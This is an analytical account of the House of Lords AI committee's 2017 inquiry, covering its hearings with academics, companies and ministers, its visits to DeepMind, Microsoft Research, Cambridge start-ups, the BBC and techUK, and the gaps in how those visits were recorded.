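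Nobody then asked Bostrom how soon general AI might arrive or how dangerous it could be, which was a missed chance with that witness. He raised the long term himself when the Bishop of Oxford asked about ethics. He said it might not be too early to commit to making the "machine intelligence era" benefit all of humanity, not just one company or country, but that he was not proposing a law for the following year.

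Asked whether Britain needed a general AI law, Wooldridge said "I think no". He would look at particular areas, such as healthcare, insurance and data protection. He thought existing data protection law was excellent, if only people applied it, but that AI raised new questions, such as whether a company that could tell from someone's Facebook posts that they were developing dementia would have to tell them. Bostrom agreed with him about legislation. The FinanceFeeds headline, *Academics advise UK Parliament against implementing general AI law*, fits two of the three witnesses. Hall spoke about the need for companies to be accountable and about ideas for new bodies to oversee data, but she took no position on a general law.

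AI Business reported that the academics were "ecstatic" about what AI could do for the British economy, and Wooldridge complained that some press reports had portrayed him as an uncritical flag-waver. He had warned about systems that cannot explain their decisions, and about cheap drones that could find a human being and explode, which he called flying landmines. But the reports had some basis, because he also used the word "extraordinary" four times in his closing answer, each time about Britain's position or its start-ups.

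### From Wooldridge's evidence to paragraph 16

Wooldridge's view of general AI directly influenced the report. His written evidence, AIC0174, is the only source the report cites for paragraph 16's verdict of "little to no progress".

The report left out some of the claim's qualifications. At the hearing, Wooldridge presented it as a provocation, the kind of thing people argue about over a pint of beer, and he was talking about conscious machines. The report defines general AI more broadly, as a machine that can think or "at least simulate convincingly" the full range of human intellectual abilities. A machine could meet that definition without being conscious, so evidence that consciousness is nowhere in sight is weak evidence about general AI as the committee defined it.

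The committee said it focused on narrow AI because such systems had made so much progress and were likely to have the greatest impact on people's lives. PoliticsHome's *The future of Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the Liberal Democrats' digital spokesperson in the Lords, took a similar view on the day of the House's debate in November 2018. It began with Elon Musk's opinion that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and praised the committee for looking beyond such eye-catching claims.

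The Entrepreneurs Network objected in a blog post that the committee's report dismissed superintelligence too quickly. The objection has force because slow progress so far is weak evidence about later danger, and safety research may need a long head start. But the committee had nine months and a remit covering the whole economy, so it had to leave something out, and it could already examine the harms from narrow systems. It could have left superintelligence out without ruling on progress towards general AI. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model could hold a conversation, write software and work through advanced mathematics, so "little to no progress" no longer described the field.

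### IBM, Sage and SAP

On 7 November the committee heard from three companies that sold AI to other businesses. As expected, all three witnesses wanted more firms to adopt AI. Their explanation of why firms were slow to do so is more useful, because it was not very flattering to their customers.

De Rozairo of SAP, a business software company, said that some manufacturers wanted to analyse a production line but had never collected any data about it. Others had data on complaints, machinery and staff training in separate places and struggled to combine them. Luke of IBM said that an insurer he had worked with saw a completely new way to assess life insurance risks. It needed data to find out whether the AI would work, but none existed because nobody had yet done business that way. It was hard to justify paying to collect the data before anyone could show a return.

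Sharma worked for Sage, which makes accounting and payroll software for small firms. She said that 55% of small businesses still relied on pen and paper, spreadsheets and scattered records. According to Sage's research, businesses spent 120 days a year on administration, which cost the economy £34 billion. She and Luke pointed out that firms could automate much of this work without AI.

Five weeks later, Lord St John of Bletso repeated Sage's figures of 120 days and £34 billion to the ministers. He also told them that almost 45% of small and medium-sized firms still used pen and paper, which does not match Sharma's number. Neither minister questioned any of these figures. Henley talked about agreements between government and particular industries, and said that businesses that did not move on would probably fail.

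### The ministers and Jérôme Pesenti

Hancock, the digital minister, and Henley, a business minister, appeared on 12 December. Hancock cited a report published that day by the consultancy Oxford Insights, which ranked Britain first in the world for readiness to adopt AI. Hollick asked how many premises would have full-fibre broadband in five years, and Hancock said the Government had "not put a figure on it". Lord Holmes asked how the new AI bodies would avoid overlapping. Hancock said an office for AI would sit between his department and Henley's, which Clement-Jones described as "in the ether somewhere".

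Lord Puttnam was worried that foreign companies kept buying promising British ones, and gave the example of the chip designer Arm. Hancock answered that "one person's sale is another person's investment", since Arm's founders could put their money into new British firms. Giddens asked the ministers not to assume that new jobs would appear just because they always had. Hancock assured him that they took the research seriously, but argued that the right policy either way was to create new jobs and train people for them. That argument is too quick, because training would not be enough if the new jobs did not come.

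Ridley asked whether the Government still used the Ministry of Defence's definition of autonomous weapons, which required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any weapon would meet that test. Hancock did not answer the question, but said that there was no internationally agreed definition and that existing humanitarian law was sufficient.

When Hollick asked whether AI needed its own regulator, Hancock said that the Information Commissioner already regulated the data on which AI depends, and that every other regulator would have to understand what AI meant for its own industry. Wooldridge had recommended much the same approach in the first session. Puttnam asked for support for an amendment to the Data Protection Bill, then going through the Lords, that would lift the salary cap at the Commissioner's office. Hancock called it "a very good point" but did not promise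 to support the amendment.

Pesenti gave evidence alone the next day, at a session the committee had arranged specially for him. He was more candid than the ministers about how the Government had handled his review with Hall. Two ministries and the Prime Minister's office had taken an interest, and the advice he received switched "every other day" between making the review more ambitious and toning it down. The number of new PhD places had gone back and forth in this way. Officials had also steered the reviewers away from the school curriculum, although Pesenti thought it a serious problem that pupils could give up mathematics before 18.

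He called the Government's £75 million for the review's proposals "a drop in the bucket", but would rather see a small start that could grow than a large promise that came to nothing. He also wanted to start small with data trusts, the review's plan to help organisations share data. A few people with legal expertise would, for example, help a city write an agreement with companies that wanted to use its transport data. After several such agreements, they would know which questions kept coming up and could produce standard terms. An independent trust to hold the data and enforce the rules for using it would come only later.

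Puttnam told him that by avoiding arguments between departments the Government had "gutted its own report". Asked for one recommendation, Pesenti proposed training 10,000 people within ten years, far more than the 300 or so places the reviewers had considered as a first step. He had an interest in the answer because he ran an AI company that needed such people, and he had said at the start that he would benefit if Britain did well.

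## Visits, training and private briefings

Between September and December 2017, members of the committee made four visits, all in London or Cambridge because the committee had no authority to travel abroad. During the inquiry they also took a lesson in programming a neural network and had a private briefing on cybersecurity. The House of Lords report has a note of each visit in its appendices, with the names of the members who went.

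| Visit | Date in 2017 | Members present |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, London | 13 September | Eight: Clement-Jones, Giddens, Grender, Hollick, Holmes, Ridley, Rock, Swinfen |
| Microsoft Research, Prowler.io, Healx and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 16 November | Six: Clement-Jones, Grender, Hollick, Ridley, Rock, St John |
| BBC Blue Room | 20 November | Six: Clement-Jones, Grender, Holmes, Levene, Puttnam, Rock |
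| Roundtable at techUK | 7 December | Five: Clement-Jones, Grender, Puttnam, Rock, St John |

Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Grender, Baroness Rock and the specialist adviser, Mateja Jamnik, went on all four visits. Baroness Bakewell and the Bishop of Oxford went on none. Attendance was higher at some hearings. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence transcript for 17 October lists ten members, including Bakewell.

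In the November 2018 debate, printed in Hansard, Lord St John also mentioned a visit to the Alan Turing Institute. The report lists no such visit. He may have meant an informal trip or been thinking of witnesses from the institute.

### DeepMind

The committee visited DeepMind a week after the deadline for written evidence and almost four weeks before the first hearing. The members met two of the company's founders, Demis Hassabis (chief executive) and Mustafa Suleyman (head of applied AI), and Joe Ledsam, a clinical research scientist.

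DeepMind's stated aim was to "solve intelligence" by understanding natural intelligence and applying that knowledge to machines. It wanted to build the first general-purpose learning machine, able to adapt to any task. Such a machine is close to what the committee later called artificial general intelligence, a field in which the committee found "little to no progress". According to the note, members heard that AI was in its infancy and that nobody could fully understand what future systems might be able to do. The note does not record how far DeepMind thought it had got.

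The members watched a program play Breakout, an arcade game in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock out bricks. The program used a Deep Q-Network, which combines a neural network with learning by trial and error. It tries different moves and uses the points that result to improve its estimates of what each possible move is worth. Over hundreds of games it learned to win more quickly than a human player. This was impressive because nobody had programmed a strategy into it, but games also suit this kind of learning because they keep score and losing does no harm.

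DeepMind's work on energy was closer to everyday use. The hosts said that data centres used up to 3% of the world's energy, and that AI had cut the energy used to cool one Google data centre by up to 40%. They also claimed a 15% improvement in the building's overall energy efficiency. The two figures are hard to compare because the note doesn't give cooling's share of the building's energy use. If the 15% refers to total energy use, that share must have been about a third or more. It is also unclear who measured the savings.

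DeepMind had built an app that helped doctors at the Royal Free Hospital in London react quickly to signs of acute kidney injury. With Moorfields Eye Hospital, it was working on a system to help patients at risk of serious eye disease be seen sooner. Cleaning and labelling the data for the eye project had taken a year. The hosts reported promising early signs and expected to publish peer-reviewed research in 2018.

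The Royal Free project was also controversial. It gave DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records, and the Information Commissioner ruled in July 2017 that the arrangement had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The note of the visit includes neither the number of records nor the ruling, but it gives the ethical issues raised by access to patient data as one reason DeepMind had set up an independent panel to review its health work.

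DeepMind worried that governments would regulate AI too early and hold back research. The group discussed whether a kite mark, a symbol showing that a product meets an agreed standard, could be a first step towards industry-led regulation. A kite mark would face the problem Koene's evidence had raised about certificates for systems that keep learning. An industry-led scheme would also give companies a large say in the standard they had to meet.

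### Cambridge

The committee's day in Cambridge began at Microsoft Research. Its laboratory director, Christopher Bishop, told members that AI was overhyped but that software development was going through a real transformation. He said that Microsoft tried not to "hoover up" the best computer science academics, because it depended on them to train the next generation. He also said that it developed its own systems using data from its staff instead of its customers.

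Bishop's deputy, Abigail Sellen, thought researchers focused too much on making AI intelligent and too little on making it intelligible. She blamed this partly on computer science courses being taught only by computer scientists. Microsoft was exploring additive models, which add up the separate effects of different factors so that a person can see how much each one contributed to the result. In a deep learning system, those effects are tangled across many layers.

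The main demonstration was InnerEye, software that marks up medical scans. Before treating a cancer with targeted X-rays, a specialist has to outline the tumour and any organs the beam must avoid. The researchers said this took at least 90 minutes by hand and up to two days in the hardest cases. InnerEye analysed a test scan in 20 seconds. The time saved in practice would be smaller, since an oncologist would still have to check and correct the result.

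InnerEye did not use deep learning, and its developers could train it on scans from fewer than 200 people. It could also have learned from oncologists' corrections, but Microsoft had not pursued this because of the implications for patients' privacy. This gave the committee a useful example of a company forgoing a product improvement because the rules on data were unsettled.

Another Microsoft researcher, Iain Buchan, suggested that better diet and lifestyle, supported by something like a phone app, could reverse type 2 diabetes in 5–10% of cases. How much AI would contribute is unclear, because much of the effect would come from the diet. Members also saw a phone app that describes objects and people to blind users, and a kit of plastic hubs and cords for teaching blind children to code.

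Prowler.io, a start-up founded in January 2016, wanted AI to make the many small decisions that keep a complicated system running. It had modelled demand for taxis in Porto, Portugal, and believed its software could make the whole system 40% more efficient. This figure was a forecast from a model, and the note mentions no street trial. The company also wanted to be able to trace each decision its software made, partly for ethical reasons and partly because it would otherwise struggle to get liability insurance.

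Prowler.io's staff argued that the industry cared too much about the quantity of data, since people can usually make a decision with very little. If they were right, the large technology companies' control of data would matter less than the committee feared. But Prowler.io was selling an alternative to systems that need large amounts of data, so it had a commercial interest in this argument.

Healx, the other start-up, had 15 employees and used AI to look for treatments for rare diseases. More than 7,000 such diseases together affect over 350 million people, but each has so few patients that drug companies rarely find it worthwhile to develop a new medicine. Healx searched medical databases and journal articles for approved drugs that might treat these diseases, but about 60% of the relevant literature was behind paywalls it could not afford. It also had to explain the limits of AI to patient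 groups who were desperate for a cure and had heard that the technology worked like magic.

The last stop was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where academics presented several projects. Zoubin Ghahramani, Adrian Weller and Tameem Adel spoke about making AI explainable. They pointed out that developers, defendants in court and accident investigators need different explanations of the same system. They also wanted to make systems trustworthy, rather than just persuade people to trust them, because scepticism is sometimes warranted.

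Sarah Dillon, who studied stories about AI, thought the real danger was systems that were incompetent or whose values did not match society's, rather than malevolent machines. Her colleague Kanta Dihal discussed Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules meant to stop robots from harming people. She found it perverse that the laws had influenced actual regulations, because Asimov's stories are usually about how the laws go wrong.

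Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin and Martina Kunz, from the neighbouring Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, warned that AI would let hackers personalise attacks on a much larger scale and that countries might enter an arms race. They were not optimistic about international restrictions. All three had signed Beard's written submission about catastrophic risk from future AI, but the note of their talk covers only misuse by people.

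The final presentation came from Marta Halina and two colleagues, who compared kinds of intelligence in nature. They said there were no good benchmarks for judging the progress of projects such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. This should have made the committee more cautious about its verdict on general AI, because without a good measure of progress, it is difficult to be confident that there has been hardly any.

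### The BBC and techUK

On 20 November the committee visited the Blue Room, a BBC team that demonstrates new media technology. Matthew Postgate, the BBC's chief technology and product officer, and his colleagues showed members what other companies were doing. Netflix adapted even its presentation of a programme to suit each viewer, and a service called Lyrebird could copy a person's voice from a small amount of data. Lyrebird later appeared in a footnote to the report's opening pages, which describe an imagined day in a life full of AI.

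The BBC's own experiments were more modest. One detected where a programme's closing credits began, a tedious job for a person. Another learned from years of archive footage how to choose camera shots. The BBC hoped that such "AI directors" would let it cover more local and regional events. Postgate also discussed the difficulty of recruiting staff and gave an estimate that only about 10,000 people in the world could program neural networks. That number depends heavily on how much skill is required, since the committee's members themselves had a lesson in programming neural networks.

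The roundtable at techUK on 7 December was meant for small and medium-sized businesses, but the 31 organisations that took part included Google, DeepMind, IBM, Cisco, Oracle and Vodafone, as well as techUK itself. Accenture's British company also attended, as did Lord Puttnam, an adviser to Accenture's Irish company.

The group thought that British investors were more cautious than American ones, and that a company could struggle to raise money to grow from about 10 employees to 100. Prowler.io, which had more than 50 employees, had told the committee that private money was not very hard to find. Both may be true, because Prowler.io, a Cambridge firm with two dozen PhDs, is unlikely to be typical.

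Many participants wanted government departments to look to British AI companies first when buying technology, which some thought would be easier after Brexit. They also wanted an ethical code and clearer guidance on sharing data. They criticised their own industry too, saying that start-ups sometimes set out to solve problems that did not exist.

Many at the roundtable also sharply criticised Innovate UK, the Government's innovation agency, which they thought was failing AI developers. The note does not name the critics, which may have made them more candid, as some might have wanted the agency's money. But Innovate UK was not there and gave no oral evidence, so it had no chance to answer them in public.

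### The programming lesson and the private meetings

ASI Data Science, a London company, taught the members how to program a neural network. Grender told the House that Clement-Jones had left the other members "in his wake". A neural network consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another, and each unit gives more weight to some numbers than to others. Training adjusts the weights until similar inputs produce consistent outputs. Programming a network helps show why black boxes are a problem, because the finished network contains many weights but no reasons for its outputs.

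The committee also had a private briefing from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on defending computer systems. The report mentions the briefing in half a sentence, without giving a date or listing who attended. Keeping such a briefing private makes sense because details of weak points could help attackers, but it also means readers can't tell whether the briefing influenced what the committee wrote about cybersecurity.

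Secrecy of that kind would not explain why there is no note of the chairman's meeting with Carolyn Nguyen, Microsoft's director of technology policy. The report calls the meeting informal. By disclosing it, the committee at least let readers know that a company with an interest in the outcome had spoken to the chairman alone.

### DeepMind, Google and Microsoft

Google, DeepMind and Microsoft submitted written evidence but did not give oral evidence. DeepMind and Microsoft also hosted visits, and Google and DeepMind attended the roundtable. It is not clear whether the committee invited any of the three to a hearing.

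Visits are recorded in much less detail than hearings. The published notes are summaries, often of the topics that "were discussed", without a transcript or numbered questions, so a reader cannot tell whether a member challenged DeepMind's energy savings or asked Bishop how Microsoft kept its customers' data out of its research.

A year later, in November 2018, Google took over DeepMind's health business. Lord Hollick, who had been on the visit, told the House that members had heard there that Google had undertaken to keep the business in London and part of DeepMind. He asked the Government about the apparent contradiction, but Lord Henley, replying for it, did not address the point. The published note of the visit does not mention the undertaking. Had DeepMind given the assurance at a hearing, anyone could have checked the exact words and judged whether Google had broken a promise or Hollick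 had remembered the assurance as firmer than it was.

The committee's approach had much in its favour. Visits let members see the technology working and talk to the people who built it, which is hard to arrange in a committee room. The committee published its notes, and the companies' written evidence was also public. It was following precedent too, as the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's 2016 report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, has an annex on a visit to DeepMind. The committee called for a review of how big technology companies might be monopolising data, so it did not simply adopt its hosts' interests. It agreed with DeepMind that a general AI law would be premature, but Wooldridge and Matt Hancock had also argued against one in public.

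The committee also questioned Julian Huppert, who chaired DeepMind Health's review panel, in public on 21 November, and UK Parliament published the transcript. He could speak about the panel's scrutiny of the health work, but he did not run the company or answer for the rest of its research. According to Parliament's notice of the hearing, the committee planned to ask the day's second panel of witnesses how the Royal Free deal had valued the 1.6 million patient records, and whether the NHS had kept any rights over the resulting app. Those witnesses were the National Data Guardian, a radiologist from another hospital and the medical director of NHS Digital. Neither witness panel included anyone from DeepMind or the Royal Free, the two parties to the deal.

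The gap was largest for Google, an obvious example of the "data-based monopolies" in the call for evidence. Apart from its written submission, its only recorded contact with the committee in its own name was at the techUK roundtable, and the note of that meeting does not attribute remarks to any company.
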